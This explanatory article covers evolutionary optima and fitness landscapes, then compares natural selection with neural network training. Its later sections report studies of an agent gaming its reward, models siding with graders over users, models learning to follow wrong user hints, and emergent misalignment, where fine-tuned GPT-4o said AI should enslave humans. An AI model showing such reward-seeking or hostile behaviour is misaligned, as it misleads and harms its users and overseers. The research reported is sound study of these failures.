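The observed values of 0.46% and 0.42% are close to the first row, where populations respond much more slowly than their optima move.

The model does not extend easily to fly wings. Rohner and Berger object that most of the evidence for it covers less than a few million years, and that fluctuations around a fixed average would not make related species resemble each other. In their data, relatedness accounts for 86% of the variation in wing shape among families. Fluctuating optima may therefore explain differences among populations, while a slower process has separated the families.

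### How far populations are from their optima

If Holstad and colleagues are right, the phenotypic gambit works for the long-run average optimum but not for the current one. In the first row of the table, a population is typically 0.95 standard deviations from the current optimum, hardly closer than if it had stayed at the average. A biologist trying to predict this year's beaks could be nearly right by working out the best beak for the seeds of the past thousand years, but would probably be wrong using only this year's seeds.

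But the exponent alone cannot establish that populations lag behind their optima. If the optima of more evolvable traits also move further, populations could sit exactly on their optima and still differ most in those traits. Holstad and colleagues measured the traits and inferred the movement of the optima from them.

The explanations for fly wings differ just as much in what they imply about whether the wings are optimal. If selection shaped development to suit the wing's needs, each species may have the best wing for its way of life. If wing shape is neutral and only its side effects matter, no shape is best, and a modeller who tried to explain why one species has its cross-veins closer together than another would be looking for an advantage that does not exist. If selection favours particular shapes but harmful side effects keep species from reaching them, the wings are below their optimum.

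To tell these possibilities apart, biologists would need wings that differ in shape but not in genes, as with the butterflies' eyespots. Flies of one inbred strain would work, because accidents of development still make their wings differ. If flies with unusual wings flew and mated as well as the rest, shape itself would probably matter little in those conditions. If they did worse, biologists could identify the optimum from the best-performing shapes and compare it with the average wing of the wild population.

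## The order of mutations in bacterial evolution

In bacteria, biologists can make every combination of a few mutations and measure how well each one works, whereas they have to infer the optimum for fly wings because they can't build every possible wing. They can then check whether selection would lead a bacterial population from an ordinary genotype to the best one. Even if a population can produce every mutation it needs, it may not reach the best genotype because the early steps reduce fitness.

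### Peaks and valleys

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype. Genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other, and a peak is a genotype that is fitter than all its neighbours. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, each new mutation either spreads through the population or disappears before the next one arises. The population then moves uphill from neighbour to neighbour and stops at the first peak it reaches. Sewall Wright, the American geneticist who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, expected real ones to have a great many peaks. In a passage quoted in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023), he wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", although innumerable other peaks would be higher.

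An invented example with two mutations, A and B, shows how a population can get stuck.

| Genotype | Fitness without sign epistasis | Fitness with sign epistasis | Fitness with reciprocal sign epistasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| B only | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| A and B | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Without sign epistasis, the population can acquire the mutations in either order. With sign epistasis, B is harmful alone but helpful once A is present, so the population has to acquire A first. It still reaches the best genotype. With reciprocal sign epistasis, each mutation is harmful without the other, like the birds' longer stays and larger throat pouches, so the population stays at a fitness of 1.00 even though a genotype with a fitness of 1.10 is only two mutations away.

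Other mutations may offer a way around such an obstacle. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical results showing that a landscape without neutral mutations can have several peaks only if some pair of mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis, but that such pairs do not guarantee several peaks. With enough loci, a landscape could have only one peak even if almost every pair showed it. A biologist who finds two mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together therefore cannot conclude that the population is stuck.

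### Five mutations in 120 orders

TEM-1 β-lactamase is a bacterial enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. It gives little protection against a newer drug, cefotaxime, but five mutations together increase resistance about 100,000-fold. Four of them each change one amino acid in the enzyme, and the fifth, g4205a, makes the cell produce more of the enzyme. The five mutations could arise in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders.

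Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, built all 32 combinations of these five mutations in *Escherichia coli*. They measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop each strain from growing, taking the median of three trials. They counted an order as accessible only if all five steps increased resistance, and found that 18 of the 120 possible orders did.

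Only two of the mutations increase resistance in the original enzyme. G238S raises it from 0.088 to 1.4 micrograms per millilitre, and E104K raises it to 0.13. Most orders, the 72 that start with one of the other three mutations, therefore fail at the first step, and 30 more fail later. If all helpful mutations are equally likely to spread, the most likely order is G238S, E104K, A42G, M182T and then g4205a, which one population in six would follow. Resistance climbs from 0.088 to 1.4, 360, 2,100, 2,900 and finally 4,100 along this path.

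The mutation M182T shows why order matters. Alone, it has no clear effect on resistance (0.063 with the mutation, 0.088 without), but in an enzyme that already has G238S it raises resistance from 1.4 to 32. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable, which helps little until G238S has reduced its stability. Both mutations are pleiotropic because each affects activity as well as stability.

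Only one of the 32 variants is a peak in this landscape. Each of the other 31 has at least one neighbour with higher resistance, so a population that keeps gaining resistance will reach the best variant whichever accessible order it follows. The experiment is therefore not evidence that evolution gets stuck, although it is sometimes taken that way. A modeller using the phenotypic gambit would have predicted the end point correctly without knowing the order. The experiment does not show whether the best of the 32 is also the best possible enzyme, because the researchers tested only five of the thousands of mutations the enzyme could have.

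The figure of 18 also depends on requiring every step to increase resistance. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed the data with one corrected measurement and allowed steps that left resistance unchanged. With both changes, 78 of the 120 orders were accessible. If two mutations can occur in a single step, there are 147 accessible paths, some with fewer than five steps.

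Many of these extra paths are unlikely, however. Roy calculated the chance that two populations would follow exactly the same path. Under the strict standard, it was 7.8% if all helpful mutations were equally likely to spread, and 20.9% if those with larger effects were more likely to. If all 120 orders were possible and equally likely, it would be 0.8%. Allowing neutral steps lowered the 7.8% only to 7.4% when such steps were a hundredth as likely as helpful ones. Roy also points out that resistance is not the same as fitness, since every variant that can withstand a given dose of the drug may do equally well at that dose. This would allow mutations that do not increase resistance.

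### Detours in a larger landscape

Weinreich's landscape has only two versions of each site, but a protein can have any of 20 amino acids at each position. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2016) covers the 20⁴ = 160,000 variants at four positions in GB1, a small part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. The researchers measured how well most of the variants folded and bound an antibody in a test tube, and used a statistical model to fill in the 6.6% with too little data. They called the result fitness, although it need not match the fitness of a bacterium.

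When Wu and colleagues allowed only the original amino acid and one alternative at each position, they found the same kind of constraint as in β-lactamase. They examined 29 sets of four mutations in which the variant with all four was the only fitness peak. In each set, between 1 and 12 of the 24 possible orders were accessible.

With all 20 amino acids available, populations could often get around reciprocal sign epistasis. In the invented example, if another amino acid, A′, at the same position as A has a fitness of 1.02 alone and 1.06 with B, the population can acquire A′, then B, and then replace A′ with A to reach 1.10, increasing its fitness at every step. In a sample of about 20,000 pairs with reciprocal sign epistasis, more than 40% had at least one detour like this. Fewer than 20% had a detour through a temporary mutation at a third position, but the researchers varied only four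 of GB1's 56 positions, and a whole protein has many more positions where such a mutation could open a detour.

The complete landscape had 30 peaks, 15 of them fitter than the original protein. When Wu and colleagues allowed only direct paths, 34% of all variants could reach all 15 of these peaks, compared with 93% when they also allowed detours. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, reports that the best variant was nearly nine times as fit as the original. That variant differs from the original at all four sites.

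GB1 was a demanding test because the researchers chose positions whose mutations interact strongly. But their analysis was too permissive in letting any amino acid change into any other in one step, whereas a change in one DNA letter can produce only about six of the 19 alternatives. When they added this restriction, populations could reach fewer variants, but detours still made a substantial difference. Populations may also be unlikely to take a path that is accessible. In the simulations, they used detours less when selection favoured large improvements more strongly.

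### Many peaks, but high ones within reach

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured fitness in living bacteria. They edited nine neighbouring DNA letters in *folA*, an *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim inhibits. Nine letters allow 4⁹ = 262,144 variants. They grew almost all of these variants together with the drug and used DNA sequencing to find which became more common.

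The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as there would be if fitness were random, and 408 of them were less fit than the normal gene. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations starting from random variants, and 76.5% ended on one of the 74 high peaks, which give at least a hundred times the normal resistance. Wright would have expected most populations to get stuck on one of the less fit peaks. In more realistic simulations, with several mutants competing at once, 73.1% reached a high peak.

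Detours mattered much less here than in GB1. The shortest accessible path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 for the shortest path of any kind. All the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at position 27 of the enzyme. Most of the successful populations acquired one of these first, which greatly increased fitness, and then climbed to one of many peaks nearby. Real bacteria might do better than the simulated ones, because the normal enzyme already has aspartate there, whereas 87% of the possible starting variants barely worked. Still, this landscape covers only three amino acids of one enzyme.

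These simulations support the gambit as a way to predict phenotypes but not genotypes. When the researchers started 1,000 populations from the same variant, the populations typically ended on about 30 different high peaks. A modeller could have predicted high resistance in most cases, but not which DNA sequence would provide it.

High peaks are harder to reach in some other landscapes. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied short stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins bind to switch genes on or off. They measured more than 30,000 binding sites for each of three proteins and found over 2,000 peaks in each landscape. Only about 10% of simulated populations reached a site that regulated its gene strongly. This was more than in comparable random landscapes, but far below the proportion for *folA*.

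Part of this difference may come from the definition of success. Westmann and colleagues counted a site as strong only if it outperformed a natural one, and for two of the three proteins the natural site already had at least 95% of the maximum strength. The data they kept also covered only 49 to 66% of the possible sequences, and a missing neighbour can make a site look like a false peak or hide a path that exists in nature. The low figure is therefore uncertain, but it is enough to show that the results for *folA* do not apply to all genes.

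### How much fitness the wrong peak costs

The number of peaks in a fitness landscape is a poor guide to how far evolution falls short of the optimum. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, a single mutation in an antibody made the landscape of the remaining mutations more rugged but the highest peak easier to reach.

The size of a peak's basin, the set of genotypes with an uphill path to it, can also be a poor guide to how often populations reach the peak. Basins overlap, so a population in the basin of the best peak may also be in the basins of many poor ones. Papkou and colleagues stressed that the basin of a typical high peak contained 69% of all variants, but Srivastava and colleagues cite Daniel Oros and Joachim Krug, who calculated in 2026 that an average basin contains about 53% of genotypes even in large landscapes with random fitness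 and four alleles per site. In 2025 Li and Zhang concluded from a range of landscapes that higher peaks generally have larger basins, but that this does not ensure that populations reach them.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose a measure based on where populations end up:

navigational ruggedness = 1 − Σ (probability of reaching a peak × its fitness relative to the highest peak)

The sum runs over all peaks. Suppose that a fifth of populations reach the highest peak, three-fifths reach one with 90% of its fitness, and a fifth reach one with 50%. The measure is 1 − (0.20 + 0.54 + 0.10) = 0.16, so populations lose 16% of the maximum fitness on average. This is close to what a user of the gambit needs to know, because a population that stops on a slightly lower peak may be almost as fit as one at the optimum.

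The measure does not include time. In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes with a single peak, on which a population that always takes the steepest step uphill would need an extremely long time to reach the top. Even at one step per second, the climb on one with only 120 loci would take longer than the age of the universe. Nobody knows whether real landscapes are like this.

### One population that learned to use citrate

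Simulations on measured landscapes start populations from a known genotype and consider only a few chosen sites. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment doesn't have these restrictions. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain, and biologists have kept them growing on a small daily supply of glucose. The medium also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it and grew several times denser.

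Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported this in 2008. The change might have required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. To find out, they restarted evolution from frozen cells saved at different points in the population's history. If the change needed only one rare mutation, cells from every period should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. But new citrate users arose only from cells saved at generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations must have made the change more likely, although it remained rare even in the later cells.

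In 2012 Blount and colleagues identified the key mutation, which placed a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to a promoter (a DNA switch) that is active when oxygen is present. Later mutations made citrate use much more efficient.

Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich argued in 2016 that the change was not inherently rare. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as its main food and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's experimental conditions. Blount and Lenski replied that rapid evolution under different conditions does not contradict the replays, which showed that history mattered under Lenski's conditions.

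Both results can be correct. Where citrate is almost the only food, even a cell that uses it badly has a large advantage. In Lenski's flasks, such a cell also has to compete for glucose with cells that have become very good at using it, and daily dilution can easily remove its lineage before its use of citrate improves. For the gambit, this means that the prediction that citrate use would evolve was good under strong direct selection, but wrong for eleven of Lenski's twelve populations over tens of thousands of generations. Those populations may have lacked the right mutations rather than been stuck on lower peaks.

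### Why some mutations arise more often

Natural selection can act only on the mutations that occur in a population, and the way genes regulate each other makes some useful mutations much more common than others. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria in an unshaken tube of broth soon use up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders then do well because they produce extra cellulose, which glues them into a mat at the surface. In earlier work, all 26 wrinkly spreaders examined had mutations in one of three genetic pathways, although the bacterium has 39 genes for enzymes that might trigger cellulose production.

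In *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways*, Lind, Farr and Rainey (2015) deleted the three usual pathways and grew 200 populations of the altered bacteria. Wrinkly spreaders appeared in 91 of them within six days, whereas every population of normal bacteria produced them within three days. They found 13 new mutational routes to the same phenotype, ten of which needed only one mutation.

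The usual pathways each have a brake that keeps the enzyme inactive. A mutation almost anywhere in a brake can disable it, whereas few mutations can switch on an enzyme that has no brake. The most common new route, which accounted for 43 of the 91 mutants, also disabled a brake, but that brake was only about 117 DNA letters long. Other new routes strengthened a promoter or joined a gene to an active neighbour, much as in Lenski's citrate-using bacteria.

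Lind and colleagues concluded that the new routes are rare because few mutations open them, not because they produce less fit bacteria. Their fitness tests only partly support this. All the single-mutation types they rebuilt could invade a population of ordinary cells, but seven of 13 lost to one of the best common types in direct competition, which could help explain why biologists seldom see the new types. Competition with the common types cannot explain why the new ones took longer to appear after the researchers had removed the usual pathways, so this delay is better evidence that the mutations themselves are rare.

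One of the rebuilt types was about 4% fitter per generation than the common type, yet it had not appeared among the original 26. A single mutation could have produced it, without a less fit intermediate, but more common mutations usually spread first. The loss of fitness was small in this case because both types solve the same problem in the same way. It could be larger when the common mutation produces a different phenotype. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations of RNA molecules by Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis in which a shape that arose often could take over the population even though mutation could also produce a fitter, rarer one.

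### How populations leave lower peaks

The more mutations are possible, the less likely a genotype is to be a peak, meaning fitter than every neighbour one mutation away. If fitness is random, a genotype with n neighbours is a peak with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 10% for nine neighbours and 0.1% for 999. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, extend this idea to sets of genotypes that produce the same phenotype. A population can drift through such a set without losing fitness and try new mutations along the way, so the set's chance of being a peak depends on the number of different phenotypes one mutation away from any of its genotypes. Experiments on a handful of sites therefore probably exaggerate how often populations get stuck. In some simulated landscapes, however, extra alleles made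 populations less likely to reach the highest peak, because they opened more paths to it but even more to other peaks.

Population size can help in opposite ways. In a small population, a slightly harmful mutation can spread by chance and carry the population into a valley, from which it may climb a higher peak. A large population can cross without entering the valley, if a cell with one harmful mutation acquires the second before selection removes it. Suppose that a population has N cells, that each of two mutations arises at rate μ per cell per generation, and that either one alone reduces fitness by s. Each single mutant then stays at a frequency of about μ/s, and new double mutants appear at a rate of about

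2Nμ²/s per generation

In a population of 100 million cells, with s at 0.05 and a mutation rate μ of one in 10 million, a double mutant appears about once in 25,000 generations. That rate is plausible if many different changes to a gene would have the same effect. If each mutation must change one particular DNA letter and μ is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a double mutant appears about once in five billion generations. Even very large populations therefore cross some valleys easily and others almost never. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which populations of intermediate size often reached the fittest first peak, because they were large enough to climb efficiently but small enough to explore.

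Recombination mostly helps before a population reaches a peak, by bringing together helpful mutations that arose in different individuals. Once the population is on a peak, recombination tends to keep it there. A rare double mutant mates almost entirely with individuals that have neither mutation, so many of its offspring inherit only one and are less fit. A double mutant with a 10% advantage can spread only if recombination separates the mutations in fewer than about 9% of its offspring. Sexual species can therefore escape a peak more easily when the two mutations lie close together on a chromosome.

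A change in the environment can remove the peak. Some of the genotypes at high peaks in the *folA* landscape also protect bacteria against a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, but at least one does not. A population with that genotype would start to evolve again if doctors switched to the modified drug. In simulations that Srivastava and colleagues discuss, changing landscapes helped populations with recombination escape from lower peaks and gave them a long-term advantage over populations without it. But a change in the environment also moves the optimum, and a population that is suddenly in a valley may die out before it can adapt.

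## The comparison with neural network training

A population of bacteria can increase its fitness only through mutations that happen to occur, whereas engineers training a neural network can calculate which small change to each part of the network would help most. Training and evolution are still similar enough that researchers in the two fields have borrowed each other's mathematics, and the phenotypic gambit has a counterpart in machine learning.

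A neural network is a computer program that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Large language models have billions of parameters. To train a network, engineers choose a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. They then reduce the loss by a method called gradient descent. They calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then move every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat both steps many times.

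The counterpart of the gambit is to predict a trained network's behaviour from its training objective alone, ignoring the network's design and the training method. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a well-known failure of such predictions. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin. Both rules earn full reward during training, so researchers could not have predicted from the objective alone which one the program would learn.

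### Two similar equations

In Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, genetic variance filters selection. A similar equation describes how a network's outputs change during training. Let f be the list of outputs, θ the list of parameters and L the loss. J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter increases by one unit. If the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the parameters at the rate

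dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ = −Jᵀ ∂L/∂f

The second equality is the chain rule. The outputs change at the rate J dθ/dt, which gives

df/dt = −K ∂L/∂f, where K = JJᵀ

Here −∂L/∂f is the direction of change in the outputs that would reduce the loss fastest, so it corresponds to β. The kernel K corresponds to G. The entry of K for two outputs is large when they depend on the same parameters in the same way.

Take a network with two parameters and two outputs:

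f₁ = θ₁

f₂ = 0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂

The first parameter affects both outputs, like a pleiotropic gene. Multiplying J by its transpose gives the following K, which has the same entries as G in the stickleback example.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Output 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the error shrinks at a rate of 1.8. If one is too low and the other too high by the same amount, it shrinks at a rate of 0.2, nine times more slowly. If both outputs start at 0 and their targets are 4 and −2, the second output rises at first, away from its target. The outputs are 1.4 and 0.3 after one unit of time, and 3.6 and −1.6 after ten.

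This parallel between G and K rests only on matching equations. G measures inherited differences among individuals, whereas K describes a single network. K may be closer to the M matrix that biologists estimated for fly wings. If an engineer made many copies of a network and nudged every parameter in each copy by a small random amount, the copies' outputs would vary and covary in proportion to K. K therefore resembles the variation that new mutations would produce before selection acts.

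Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, matches the two processes differently. The Price equation divides the change in any average into the part due to some members becoming more common and the part due to the members themselves changing. Frank uses it to write learning updates as a force multiplied by a metric, plus terms for bias and noise. In Lande's equation, the force is the selection gradient and the metric is a covariance matrix. In gradient descent, the force is the gradient and the metric is the same step size for every parameter. The uneven filter K appears only in the equation for the outputs.

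Frank describes this law as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. It can help researchers translate results between the two fields, but it is not evidence that evolution and training tend to reach similar solutions.

### Solutions that fit equally well

Now suppose the training examples cover only the first output, with a target of 1. Gradient descent raises θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ at 0, because θ₂ does not affect the loss. The second output rises to 0.8, although the loss does not include it. This change is analogous to a correlated response in a population. Selection on the second trait could later reverse a correlated response, but this network has no error signal for its second output, so the output stays at 0.8.

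Many other solutions fit the example just as well. In one, θ₂ is −4/3 and the second output is 0, but gradient descent starting from zero never reaches it. Researchers call this tendency to reach some well-fitting solutions and not others implicit bias. It depends partly on the network's design. A network with f₁ = θ₁ and f₂ = θ₂ can produce all the same pairs of outputs, but the same training would leave its second output at 0. Implicit bias also depends on the optimizer, the rule for turning a gradient into a step. An optimizer whose metric exactly cancelled the unevenness of K would take the original network to the solution with θ₂ at −4/3.

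Another source of bias is that some outputs are much easier to reach by chance. The physicist Ard Louis, who also worked on the RNA simulations in which common shapes beat fitter but rarer ones, has studied this with several colleagues. In 2018 they argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that a network with random parameters is most likely to compute a simple function. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) applies one formula to both RNA and neural networks:

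P(x) ≤ 2^(−aC(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x, and C(x) is the complexity of x, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the system. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit on the probability. For RNA, the input is a genetic sequence and the output is a folded shape. For a network, the input is a set of parameters and the output is the function the network computes.

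This parallel is stronger than the one between G and K, because Louis and colleagues checked the formula against examples of both systems. But the formula applies to random inputs, and neither selection nor gradient descent is a random search. It suggests which solutions are easy to find, but not which ones selection or training will finally favour.

### What biologists have borrowed from learning theory

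Natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future usefulness, yet some organisms seem to vary in ways that help them adapt to new conditions. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, suggest that learning theory could explain this. A neural network can respond well to new examples if they share regularities with its training examples. A population might likewise evolve patterns of variation that suit new environments, provided that these resemble past ones. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the link between learning and evolution as "much more than a superficial analogy". The idea bears on the dispute about sticklebacks and anoles, because a genetic correlation that looks like an obstacle could be something the population "learned" from past selection.

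Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested a prediction of this idea with simulated gene networks. The networks controlled the development of imaginary insects with four features, such as forewings and antennae. Eight combinations of features were each ideal in some environment, but the populations experienced only three of those environments, in turn. The researchers then gave the evolved networks random starting states and recorded which insects developed.

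When the environment changed every 40,000 generations, the networks mostly produced the three insects that selection had favoured, and occasionally three of the other five. Over time they matched the past environments better and new ones worse. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and they sometimes counter it by penalizing connections. When Kouvaris and colleagues made each connection reduce the organism's fitness, the networks produced all eight insects.

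Here a result from machine learning correctly predicted the outcome of a simulation of evolution, so the comparison rests on more than matching equations. But the conditions of the simulation were favourable. The researchers built every environment from the same few parts, and a penalty on connections that was slightly too high prevented the networks from learning anything. The simulation does not show whether natural environments are regular enough, or the penalty on connections between real genes large enough, for the same result to hold.

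Selection may also limit complexity without any such penalty. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) starts from the fact that the same equation describes how selection changes the frequencies of competing types and how the probabilities of competing hypotheses are updated. In its simulations, the fittest type in any one generation usually came from the most complex group, but it was a different type each time, because complex types fitted the chance conditions of that generation. The types that eventually took over were about as complex as the environment required.

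Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In machine learning, networks with more parameters than their data seem to need often generalize better than smaller ones, so Frank suggests that more complex gene regulation makes populations more evolvable. The two results may apply to different situations. Rappeport and Nitzan's model has no mutation, so selection acts only on a fixed set of types, whereas Frank considers systems that find new solutions by adjusting many parameters. Biologists who apply learning theory to a population therefore have to decide which of these it resembles.

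### Selection among a model's answers

One common way of training language models is closer to natural selection than plain error correction is. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The possible answers form a kind of population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation then applies to any trait of the answers:

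change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here s is the degree to which an answer shows the trait, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability, and E is an average over answers. The last term is zero for a trait that anyone can identify from the answer alone. A trait that is not itself rewarded will therefore spread if the answers that show it happen to score well. If no answer shows the trait, it cannot spread, just as a population cannot respond to selection without genetic variance.

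Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the model's reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, trained three models for each setting, and tested all of them with wrong hints.

| Share of training hints that were correct | Models that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
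|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Someone who knew only the objective would have predicted that every model would learn to do arithmetic well. Models trained without hints did, answering 99% of the test questions correctly. Following every hint in the 50% setting would have earned only about half of the available reward, so the model that ended up doing this was probably far below its optimum. It may have been stuck there, or it may have needed more than 100 training updates to improve.

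The Price equation accounted for the change in hint-following to within 0.016, on a scale where 1 means always following. But the equation is true by definition, so this agreement confirms that the researchers measured its terms well. They acknowledge that the equation explains past changes and does not predict future ones.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for reinforcement learning that contains both a population of answers and a kernel, K. An answer's probability changes in proportion to its current probability, as in models of natural selection, and K determines how rewards for other answers affect it. If training concentrates on a few kinds of answer, little variety may remain for later rewards to act on. Gradient descent on fixed examples has no population of answers to deplete in this way.

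Researchers have also tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please whatever scores them. Højmark and colleagues took versions of a model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. The variety of training tasks might explain such differences. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training favours a general strategy of seeking reward over separate habits for each task. If the toy model is right, two training runs with the same kind of reward can produce different motives because one covers more tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*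 (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments.

### Emergent misalignment

A striking example of an unrequested change comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50%. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

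In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the user in the examples had explicitly asked for security flaws, perhaps for a class. They suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as the content. Training on number sequences full of figures such as 666 also produced broad misalignment.

Emergent misalignment resembles a correlated response, because training that changed one behaviour also changed others that the objective did not cover. In terms of K, this would happen if the answers to coding requests and to ordinary questions depended on many of the same parameters in the same way. Betley and colleagues did not calculate K, so this explanation again rests on matching equations, but some evidence fits it. If the explanation is right, the effect should be strongest for questions that resemble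 the training examples, and the models did give more misaligned answers when the researchers asked for replies as code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the more the network's internal activity on a test question overlapped with its activity on the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two.

There is also evidence of a shared cause inside the network. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers identified a single direction in a model's internal activity associated with misalignment. Adding this direction to an ordinary model made up to half of its answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model undid the misalignment. The direction therefore acts much like a pleiotropic gene. The experiment does not explain why training changed the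 direction when the model could in principle have learned only to write insecure code.

The two-output network suggests one reason. Its first output can stand for insecure code and its second for harmful answers elsewhere. If the examples cover only the first output, its error falls to 10% of its starting value in 2.3 units of time, and the second output rises as well. If the examples also require the second output to stay at 0, the first takes 8.0 units to reach the same error, because most of the remaining error lies in the slow direction. So the narrow solution is harder to learn even though it fits the coding examples equally well.

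*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrow solution in a real model. They tried 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time, on one model and one subject. No schedule improved behaviour on other subjects without raising the training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, but it is weak evidence that narrow solutions are rare. In the two-output network, changing the schedule would change the speed of training but not its path, so such a search would fail even though narrow solutions exist.

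Other researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as a comparison with genetic correlations implies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this result depended largely on response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign a model repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, which conflicts with the idea of a single controlling direction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates change substantially with the scoring method, and describes the reason for the broad effect as still contested. The claim that narrow training can change broad behaviour is well supported, but the size and cause of the effect are much less certain.

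### Where the comparison fails

Each training step passes on all of a network's parameters together, and nothing in training corresponds to segregation. A network therefore cannot be in the position of the sickle-cell population, in which segregation breaks up the fittest genotype every generation.

The filters also change for different reasons. Frank notes that strong selection uses up variation in the direction it favours, and female choice may have done this in *D. serrata*. K changes only when the parameters move to values where the outputs are more or less sensitive to them. In the two-output network, it stays constant throughout training. Engineers can also choose an optimizer with a different metric, whereas a population is limited to the variation it has.

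Low fitness peaks can trap a population when mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis. Gradient descent can also stop at a point that no small change improves, but this is probably a smaller problem for large networks. A large network usually has many routes to low loss, because they are all blocked only if every one of a very large number of directions raises the loss. The extra amino acid choices in the GB1 protein opened detours for a similar reason.

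The two kinds of prediction therefore tend to go wrong in different ways. A biologist who relies on the gambit is wrong when the population falls short of its optimum. The coin-collecting program reached full reward, but the prediction that it would look for coins was still wrong. Its trainers could have prevented this by placing the coin elsewhere in some levels, so that only one of the two rules earned full reward.
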